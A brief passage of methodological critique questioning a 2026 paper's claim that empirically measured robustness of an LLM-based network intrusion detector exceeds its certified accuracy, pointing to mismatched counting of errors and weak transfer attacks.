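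The size of the gap between test results and certificates can also mislead. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports measured robustness up to 30 percentage points above certified accuracy for l2 changes, and attributes the gap to using only 200 noisy copies. But the measured figure leaves out inputs the detector already got wrong, while the certified figure counts them as failures. The tests also used attacks prepared in advance against a different model, so a stronger attacker might have closed part of the gap.
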